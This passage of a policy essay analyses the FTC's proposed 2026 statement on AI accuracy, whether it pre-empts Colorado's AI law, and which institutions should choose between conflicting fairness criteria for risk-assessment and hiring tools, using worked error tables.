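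Complying with a state law is no excuse under this theory. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives Colorado's "recently revised" law as a possible motive for the steering. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) goes further and says Colorado appears to be coercing companies into changing their models' output to advance the state's ideology. It adds that federal law impliedly overrides such a law to the extent the two conflict.

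*Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) points out that Colorado had already repealed the rules at the centre of this dispute. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC responds that the new law raises similar concerns because developers may still be liable for discrimination by their customers. That liability does give developers an incentive to reduce disparities, but Title VII gives employers the same incentive in hiring, and it isn't generally read as requiring them to deceive anyone.

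The FTC's case is strongest when a company makes a specific claim about accuracy. Sayyed (2026), in a comment supporting part of the proposal, agrees that AI products are not exempt from section 5 and lists earlier cases about exaggerated claims. One concerned Workado, which had misrepresented the accuracy of a tool for detecting AI-written text. If a vendor advertises a hiring tool as the most accurate it can build, but has secretly made it less accurate to narrow a racial gap, an employer who relied on the advertisement has a legitimate complaint.

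### Can a company obey both?

When a federal law displaces a state law, courts call this *pre-emption*. Congress can include a clause that expressly pre-empts state laws, but the FTC acknowledges that the FTC Act has none. Even without one, a state law gives way under *impossibility pre-emption* if nobody can obey both it and the federal law, as with the hypothetical avocado rules in *Florida Lime*.

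Courts do not readily accept that a company cannot obey two laws at once. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a drug company argued that it could not give the stronger warning Vermont law required because a federal agency had approved its label. The Supreme Court disagreed, since federal rules let the company strengthen the warning first and seek approval afterwards. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), makers of generic drugs won on a similar argument. Federal law required their labels to match those of the brand-name drugs, so they could not have added the warning without the government's help. The test is therefore whether a company could lawfully have met both requirements on its own.

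To test the FTC's theory, assume a much stricter state law than Colorado's, one that requires equal error rates. In the running example, one way to comply raises the hiring tool's errors from 420 to 600 among 2,000 people. The vendor has several options:

| What the vendor does | State law | FTC's ban on deception |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the tool alone and advertises it as the most accurate version | Broken | Obeyed |
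| Adjusts it and still advertises it as the most accurate version | Obeyed | Broken |
| Adjusts it and clearly explains the change and its cost | Obeyed | Obeyed |

The last row means that a vendor can comply with both requirements. Under the FTC's own text, a company may avert deception with "truthful, non-misleading representations about the aims of its model". The requirements would conflict only if the state also prohibited the vendor from explaining the change. Colorado's new law does nearly the opposite by requiring documentation for the businesses that use a tool and notices for the people the tool affects.

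Adjusting a tool to make it fairer can also make it more accurate. Chouldechova's reinterpretation of the COMPAS scores, for example, raised their overall accuracy. A company that improved a tool in this way would have less to disclose.

The FTC's best reply is that adequate disclosure may be very difficult. The proposal requires disclosure to be prominent and persistent enough to change what people expect, and a sentence in the terms of service would not be enough. Arnold & Porter notes that these people may include employees whom a company assesses with the tool, as well as the customers who buy it. It is also unclear whether a general statement that outputs comply with discrimination law would suffice. If the FTC rejected every practical form of disclosure, it would create the conflict itself, much as an official can by setting a tolerance at zero. But a court would first have to agree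 that the FTC Act requires so much, and uncertainty about how to comply does not make compliance impossible.

*Obstacle pre-emption* is a better argument for the FTC. Under this doctrine, federal law can override a state law even if companies can obey both, as long as the state law obstructs Congress's purposes. The FTC might argue that laws like Colorado's make hidden distortion more likely, because they push developers to alter outputs in ways that are hard to explain. The argument would be stronger if Congress had wanted AI systems to put accuracy above other goals. But Section 5 bans unfair and deceptive business practices in general, and a state law that makes companies disclose more about their tools seems to serve that purpose.

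### Objections to the statement

The ACLU, EPIC and the coalition that includes EFF urged the FTC to abandon the proposal. Their comments challenge the FTC's view of what consumers expect, its legal authority and the proposal's effect on free speech.

EPIC argues that reasonable consumers expect companies to obey the law, including state laws against discrimination. On that view, a tool adjusted to comply with the law gives people what they expect, and one that discriminates is more likely to deceive them. It cites a poll in which 75% of respondents favoured making companies prove that AI used for jobs, loans and housing does not discriminate. The ACLU cites a British survey in which 91% thought AI systems should treat people fairly.

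These figures show what people want, not what they believe a product already does. The FTC's evidence is no better. EFF and its allies observe that the proposal cites no survey or complaint data, and that the advertisements it quotes make different promises. xAI describes Grok as "truth-seeking", while Anthropic describes its model Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure". A customer who read both could reasonably conclude that AI companies pursue different mixes of goals. A survey asking employers what they think a hiring tool is designed to do would be more useful than either side's evidence.

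EPIC also contends that algorithmic discrimination can be an unfair practice under section 5. If so, the FTC could be discouraging companies from obeying the Act it enforces. In its August announcement, the agency rejected that reading for cases that rest on disparate impact alone, but the courts ultimately decide what the Act means.

The objection about authority is the strongest. A policy statement explains how an agency reads the law and does not create legal duties. EFF and its allies cite *Comcast v. FCC* (2010), in which a federal appeals court refused to let the communications regulator enforce an internet policy statement against a cable company. They also examine the only case the FTC cites on pre-emption, *Schneidewind v. ANR Pipeline Co.* (1988). The Supreme Court set aside a Michigan law on gas pipeline financing in that case, but only because Congress had given a federal agency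 detailed control over the interstate gas business. The FTC has no comparable control over AI. The ACLU adds that courts assess pre-emption by comparing a specific state rule with a specific federal one, so an agency cannot settle the question in the abstract. Since *Loper Bright*, judges also owe less deference to an agency's reading of its own statute.

The ACLU and the EFF coalition both argue that choosing what a chatbot will and will not write is an editorial decision, which the First Amendment protects from government judgements about truth or ideology. But developers could use the same argument against state laws. The ACLU avoids much of this difficulty by distinguishing expression from conduct. Writing an essay is speech, whereas rejecting a job applicant is conduct that governments have regulated for decades, whether a person or a program does it. That distinction protects laws about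 hiring and lending tools better than it would protect a law about what chatbots may say.

Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* offers a more relaxed reading, arguing that the statement's legal analysis covers only what companies claim about their models, not what the models write, so it adds little to existing law. That may correctly predict what the FTC could win in court, but the proposal could still affect companies that never go to court. EFF and its allies warn that the cost of an investigation can change a company's behaviour even when the agency's legal theory is weak. A vendor might stop testing for racial gaps, or stop correcting them, to avoid attracting attention.

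Some effects of the FTC's proposed policy statement could be more useful. *FTC proposes policy statement addressing AI accuracy under state AI laws*, by the law firm Steptoe, suggests that companies consider whether their records identify competing goals and document decisions about how to steer a model. A company that kept such records would have to write down which requirement it had relaxed and by how much.

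#### Where the dispute stands

The FTC's commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comments on the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), and the comment period closed on 31 July 2026. At the end of August, the Federal Register, the government's official journal, still listed the statement as a proposal with no effective date. Even a final version would not repeal Colorado's law. To establish pre-emption, someone would have to persuade a court that a particular duty in that law conflicts with section 5.

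xAI's suit was continuing in early October, according to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, who also reported that enforcement was suspended. Colorado's attorney general had scheduled a hearing for 26 October on detailed rules under the new law. The suit began as a challenge to the 2024 law, so the state's decision to replace that law may have removed much of what the court would have had to decide.

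## Who should make the choice?

Whoever settles a conflict between fairness criteria also decides who suffers from a tool's mistakes. Suppose a county jails everyone the tool in the running example flags and releases everyone else. It can have any two of equal predictive values, equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. The mistakes among 1,000 people in each group depend on which requirement it gives up:

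| Requirement that gives way | Harmless people jailed, A | Harmless people jailed, B | Reoffenders released, A | Reoffenders released, B | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal false positive rates | 150 | 60 | 150 | 60 | 420 |
| Equal predictive values | 150 | 240 | 150 | 60 | 600 |
| Equal false negative rates | 38 | 60 | 412 | 60 | 570 |

Harmless people in group A would choose the last row, but the victims of the 262 extra reoffenders would not. Statistics cannot settle that disagreement, so someone has to judge whose loss matters more.

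### Legislatures

The democratic argument for legislatures is that the choice distributes burdens among citizens, so it should be made by people they can vote out. If the county gives up equal predictive values, it jails 180 more harmless people in group B. Their relatives can campaign against a legislator who voted for that, but they will probably never learn which engineer set a weight at 1.48. A legislature can also reduce the harm, for example by compensating people whom the county jails by mistake.

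But legislators rarely return to a subject, and they often write a law before anyone has the data. A statute that ranks equal false negative rates last may look harmless to someone who expects the groups to have similar base rates. With base rates of 50% and 20%, it results in the release of 262 more reoffenders. Florida's drafters ranked their redistricting standards but did not provide for a conflict with the federal Constitution. Idaho's legislators deleted their bias test instead of fixing it.

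Even with the data, a legislature might have no stable preference. Suppose it has three blocs of equal size. One wants the fewest mistakes overall. Another wants harmless people to face the same risk of jail in both groups and, after that, wants to jail as few of them as possible. The last wants to release as few reoffenders as possible and breaks ties in favour of equal risk for the harmless. By the figures above, they would give up the requirements in this order:

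| Bloc | Would give up first | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest mistakes | Equal false positive rates | Equal false negative rates | Equal predictive values |
| Equal risk for the harmless | Equal false negative rates | Equal predictive values | Equal false positive rates |
| Fewest reoffenders released | Equal predictive values | Equal false positive rates | Equal false negative rates |

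Two of the legislature's three blocs would rather give up equal false positive rates than equal false negative rates. Two would rather give up equal false negative rates than equal predictive values, and two would rather give up equal predictive values than equal false positive rates. Whichever one the legislature gives up, a majority would rather give up another. The French mathematician Condorcet described this problem in the eighteenth century. The result depends on the order of the votes, so it depends on who sets the agenda.

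That is a reason to doubt that every ranking in a statute expresses a settled majority view. It is a weaker reason for giving the choice to someone else, since panels of judges and committees of officials also vote and can produce the same cycles.

### Courts

A majority can put the burden on a minority. If most voters belong to group B, their representatives may accept a tool that makes harmless people in group A four times as likely to go to jail. Judges with secure jobs do not need those votes, and they have to publish reasons that the losing side can challenge on appeal. How much this protects a minority depends on how the judges read the law. *Callais*, for example, narrowed the protection that the Voting Rights Act gives minority voters.

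Courts also act late and rule on the facts of one case. A defendant from group A whom the county wrongly jailed can prove that the tool made a mistake, but one mistake is consistent with a false positive rate of either 30% or 7.5%. To show a disparity, the defendant needs records on hundreds of other people.

The *Loomis* case shows how little judges may know about how risk scores are calculated. *Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) reports that when Eric Loomis asked the U.S. Supreme Court to hear his challenge to COMPAS, the federal government conceded that using gender in such scores raised "a serious constitutional question". The government still advised the Court not to take the case, partly because nobody could tell how COMPAS accounted for gender, and the Court declined to hear it in 2017.

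Wisconsin had said that it gave men and women the same assessment and then compared each offender with a "norming" group of the same gender. If women reoffend less often than men, using sex as an input to the prediction lowers women's scores, but ranking women only against other women removes that advantage. A court cannot tell whether the software helps men or women without knowing which method it uses.

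The legal doctrines may be a problem too. Ralph Richard Banks and three co-authors argue that current doctrine is poorly equipped for the ways AI may reinforce inequality between groups, according to the abstract of their essay in Legal Theory Blog's *Banks et al. on Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (2026).

### Agencies, engineers and vendors

The people who run a system see its data and can revise it. If group B's base rate changed, an engineer could adjust the tool within days, while a legislature might take years. According to *The Automated Administrative State*, agencies are given so much power "because they respond expertly and nimbly to evolving conditions". The article questions whether this reason still holds once agencies automate, because people who lost benefits or rights have exposed a pattern of bizarre and unintelligible results.

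The data agencies see can also be lopsided. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) gives the example of the American no-fly list. Officials might well study the matching algorithm and fix it if a terrorist boarded a plane, but probably not if it flagged a four-year-old. A pretrial agency has the same problem, because it hears about released defendants who reoffend but never finds out which jailed defendants were harmless. An agency left to revise the tool on that evidence would tend to flag more people.

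Citron's main argument is that programmers make rules when they turn policy into code. American agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and answer them. Programmers who built systems for benefits such as Medicaid changed the rules as they coded them, often without meaning to, and nobody commented because the code was closed. Citron does not think good intentions excuse the agency, because courts look at what agencies do. An appeals court once decided that an agency had in effect adopted a rule by following a policy statement in about 292 of 300 cases, and software that applies one cut-off to every defendant is even more consistent.

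Most of Citron's examples concern code that distorted an existing rule. The argument seems even stronger for a fairness conflict, where the code ranks requirements that the law leaves unranked. Rules that only clarify existing law do not need public comment, so an agency could reply that it was just interpreting a word such as "bias". Citron answers that outsiders who cannot read the code cannot check whether it clarifies the law or changes it.

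More recent cases fit the argument. The US immigration enforcement agency stopped its risk assessment tool from recommending release just by changing a setting. Tech Policy Press' *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* cites an estimate that this cut releases by half. *Evaluation as Due Process*, by Ho, Martin and colleagues, describes a state agency that claimed its AI system had "taught itself" all the state's eligibility rules, which would mean that not even a programmer had written them down.

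#### Buying a policy

Many agencies buy their software, so they have no programmers to blame. Mulligan and Bamberger argue that such purchases are policymaking, but that governments treat them like purchases of office furniture. Contracts are generally exempt from public comment, and usually only a losing bidder can challenge one. Agencies typically have no say in whether a system errs toward false positives or false negatives. Mulligan and Bamberger cite a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who requested records about six algorithmic programs from 42 agencies in 23 states. Only one jurisdiction provided both its algorithm and details of how the developers had built it.

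A food stamp case from 2002 illustrates the danger. The US Department of Agriculture used software to look for shops committing fraud, and disqualified several grocers who served Muslim East African communities. The suspicious signs included purchases minutes apart, unusually large purchases and totals in whole dollars. But women in these communities often shopped together, families without cars bought meat in bulk, sometimes a whole goat, and customers ordered by price instead of weight. Someone had decided to apply one model of normal shopping to everyone. Mulligan and Bamberger consider that a policy decision because it determines which communities the errors affect.

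They want agencies to explain such choices publicly, consult experts and the public, and buy software that shows staff which settings involve value judgements. They ask for this only when a design choice limits what officials can later decide or favours one set of values over another, as the choice of a fairness criterion clearly does.

Agencies may struggle to do this. In 2025 the federal government closed 18F, one of the technology teams that Mulligan and Bamberger offered as models. Giulia Cusenza writes in an abstract for the Law and Technology Workshop (2025) that governments still buy most of their AI from private vendors, and asks whether state contracts really regulate what the software does.

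### The people affected

Wong argues in *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness* that choosing a fairness measure is first of all a political question. Wong starts from the impossibility theorems, which mean that every choice of measure favours somebody. Judges want flags to be reliable, which predictive parity helps with, while minority defendants want to be no more likely than others to be wrongly flagged. Wong relies on the democratic principle that people significantly affected by a decision should have a say in it.

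To put this into practice, Wong borrows a framework that Norman Daniels and James Sabin devised for health services that cannot afford every treatment. They did not expect patients to agree on which treatments to fund, so they asked what would make a decision legitimate even to those who lost. Their framework requires decision-makers to publish the decision and their reasons, which must be ones that fair-minded people would consider relevant. People must be able to challenge the decision and have it revised, and a regulator must enforce these conditions.

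"Fair-minded" is vague, so Wong considers a stricter condition from Gabriele Badano, which favours the option most acceptable to the people who like it least. In the county's case, this counts against giving up equal predictive values, which jails 180 more harmless people in group B without sparing anyone in group A. It helps less with the other two rows, where someone still has to weigh 112 harmless people in group A, whom the county would otherwise jail, against the victims of 262 released reoffenders. Wong accepts that the condition shows whose claims to examine but cannot rank them.

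Wong also leaves open how to run the discussion and whether non-citizens should take part. Defendants can speak through lawyers and campaign groups, but future victims do not know who they are. People can also be heard without having any power over the decision. Amsterdam, for example, continued with Smart Check against the advice of its welfare recipients' council.

A vote would be simpler. Wong discusses researchers who asked people online to vote on which inputs an algorithm could fairly use, and objects that such a vote only adds up preferences, without requiring voters to give reasons or respond to each other's.

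### What people say they prefer

Researchers have nonetheless tried to find out which criterion the public would choose. In an early attempt, *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (Srivastava, Heidari and Krause, 2019) recruited 100 online workers for a scenario about predicting crime and 100 for one about predicting skin cancer. Each participant saw up to 20 pairs of imaginary algorithms and was asked which algorithm in each pair was more discriminatory. The two were always equally accurate. For each pair, the screen showed ten people's race and sex, what really happened to them and what each algorithm had predicted.

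The researchers then calculated which of four criteria best explained each person's answers. Demographic parity best explained the answers of 80% of participants in the crime scenario and 73% in the cancer scenario. Equal false negative rates best explained the answers of 4% in the crime scenario and none in the cancer scenario. This surprised the researchers, who had expected most people to care about error rates for crime and equal accuracy for cancer.

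The four criteria did not include equal false positive rates, which was ProPublica's concern. When the researchers replaced demographic parity with that criterion, they could not confidently match most participants with any criterion. People may also have favoured demographic parity because it is the easiest to see. Anyone can count how many Black defendants an algorithm flagged, but *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) points out that even college-educated people cannot reliably calculate group percentages in their heads. Srivastava and colleagues tried to allow for this by showing a smaller sample the calculated disparities. Demographic parity still matched 17 of 20 people for crime, but only 9 of 20 for cancer.

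*I think this is fair* (2025) found almost the opposite. Its 26 participants who focused on the fairness of outcomes chose metrics for particular characteristics, such as being a foreign worker, and set their own tolerances. None of their 128 choices was demographic parity, but 18 were a conditional version of demographic parity, which compares selection rates only among people who are alike in some relevant way. Another 18 were consistency, which means that similar people get similar results, and 10 were error-rate balance.

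Opinion may have changed in six years, but the difference in method is a more likely explanation. The earlier study inferred people's criteria from their reactions to examples, while the later one recorded which metrics they selected.

Information about the cause of a disparity also changes the answers. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, surveyed 85 people, mostly with some technical background, about a system for detecting cancer. In one question, a model trained only on race A was 88% accurate and a model trained only on race B was 78% accurate. Participants rated the fairness of three combined systems:

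| | Accuracy for race A | Accuracy for race B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal at the higher level | 88% | 88% |
| Equal at the average | 83% | 83% |
| Gap preserved | 88% | 78% |

When the separate models performed equally well, or the question did not mention their performance, people preferred systems with equal accuracy. When the separate models differed by ten points, the system that preserved this gap got the highest average rating. This is odd, because a system with equal accuracy was better for race B and no worse for race A. The statistical evidence that people preferred the system with the gap was fairly weak, and technically minded participants may have doubted that anyone could build the equal one.

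The preference was clearer when the race with less training data had the more accurate model. When the race with more data had the more accurate model, ratings of the three systems did not differ significantly. People seem to tolerate a gap more if they think one group is harder to predict than if they suspect the developers collected too little data about it.

People's preferences also depend on the stakes. In a separate survey, Srivastava and colleagues asked people to choose among algorithms, including one with 94% accuracy overall, but 89% for women and 99% for men, and one with 86% for both. More people gave priority to accuracy when the algorithm predicted skin cancer than when it predicted the severity of flu, and when it affected jail time than when it affected the amount of bail.

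A legislature could therefore get different answers by changing the setting, the information or the list of options. *Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) objects more fundamentally that such surveys assume people are good judges of what is fair. A majority from group B might honestly prefer the rule that jails more people from group A. The experiments seem more useful for learning which explanations people can follow than for choosing a criterion. Srivastava and colleagues also acknowledge that their participants had nothing at stake and might have answered differently if an algorithm were going to judge them.

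### Dividing the work

None of these candidates has to make the whole decision. A legislature could rank the requirements and let an agency set the tolerances. Suppose a statute for the county puts equal false negative rates first, equal predictive values second and equal false positive rates last. The agency keeps group A's results fixed and uses whatever tolerance it has for predictive values to narrow the gap in false positive rates:

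| Tolerance for predictive values | Harmless people jailed in B | Gap in false positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 22.5 points |
| 5 points | 75 | 20.6 points |
| 10 points | 93 | 18.4 points |
| 20 points | 140 | 12.5 points |
| 33.2 points | 240 | None |

With no limit on the tolerance, the agency could reach the bottom row and reverse the legislature's ranking. The statute therefore needs a maximum.

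The legislature should probably let the agency set the exact tolerance, because a sensible tolerance depends on how much data there is. Ferrara recommends working out the smallest disparity that a sample of a given size can reveal. The county's tool flags 500 people in group A and 200 in group B. Even if its predictive values were equal for the two groups, chance would produce a gap of more than five points in about one test out of five. If the legislature fixed the tolerance at five points, many compliant tools would fail.

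The statute would still not determine whether the agency should use its tolerance. With a tolerance of ten points, the agency could jail 33 more harmless people in group B to bring the false positive rates closer together, without helping anyone in group A.

#### A duty to publish

The county could also be required to publish which requirement it relaxed and by how much. A useful notice would state that the county kept predictive values and false negative rates equal, but jails 30% of harmless people in group A and 7.5% in group B. It would also state that equalizing those rates by changing only group B's results would mean jailing 180 more harmless people. Wong would require the county to explain all this in plain language, including who gains and who loses.

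The law would have to prescribe the format. The same disparity can be reported as a gap of 22.5 percentage points, a risk four times as high, or a difference of 90 people, and an official who wants to avoid trouble can pick whichever sounds smallest.

Numbers alone do not justify a choice. Binns (2017) argues in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* that decision-makers owe people justifications based on public reason, meaning reasons that citizens with different moral views can share. "The vendor recommended it" would not qualify. Pamuk warns in *Beyond Transparency* that transparency can leave the public dependent on AI experts and officials. A county could reduce that dependence by paying for an independent analyst to help defendants' groups check the notice. But a duty to publish does not establish that the county chose well or require anyone to change the tool in response.

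#### Referral back to the legislature

An agency or court that finds a conflict could send it back to the legislature with the figures. Britain has a similar procedure for human rights. A court that cannot reconcile a statute with the Human Rights Act may declare them incompatible, but the statute stays in force until Parliament changes it, which can take years. In 2007 a Scottish court declared the ban on prisoners voting incompatible, and ten years later Parliament had still not amended it.

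In the running example, referral would give legislators the table of mistakes that they lacked when they wrote the law. They would also see which group gains from each option, so they might vote for the one that favors their own supporters, much as Congress did when it chose a formula for dividing House seats in 1941. The three blocs could still keep switching between options without settling on one.

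The hardest question is what the county should do until the legislature decides. If it keeps its tool and handles 2,000 similar people a year, it will jail 150 harmless people from group A and 60 from group B each year until the legislature acts. If it has to suspend the tool, judges will decide alone and face the same conflict without measuring it. The interim rule may last for years, so a statute that provides for referral should specify it.

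#### Expiry dates

A permission to relax a requirement could lapse after a fixed period, which would force someone to look at new data. Suppose the county is allowed unequal false positive rates for three years, and in that time group B's base rate rises from 20% to 40%. If the tool's predictive values and false negative rates stay the same, the county now jails 20% of harmless people in group B, and the gap between the groups has fallen from 22.5 points to 10. Equalizing the rates would mean jailing 60 more harmless people instead of 180. A legislature that rejected equal rates before might accept them now, or might decide that a ten-point gap no longer needs correcting.

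But if nobody renews the permission, all three requirements apply again, and no realistic tool can meet them all. The law needs a fallback for that case, and anyone who prefers the fallback has a reason to block renewal.

These arrangements work better in combination. The legislature could rank the requirements and cap the tolerances, and the agency could set the tolerances after public comment and publish the results. Conflicts that exceed the cap would go back to the legislature, with an interim rule already in place, and the ranking would expire unless the legislature renewed it. Elected officials would then make the main choice, and the agency would make the decisions that depend on data. Someone would still have to decide which groups to compare. A tool that satisfies the statute for groups A and B could treat women in group A much worse than men in group B, and nobody would have to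 publish that figure unless someone had required it.
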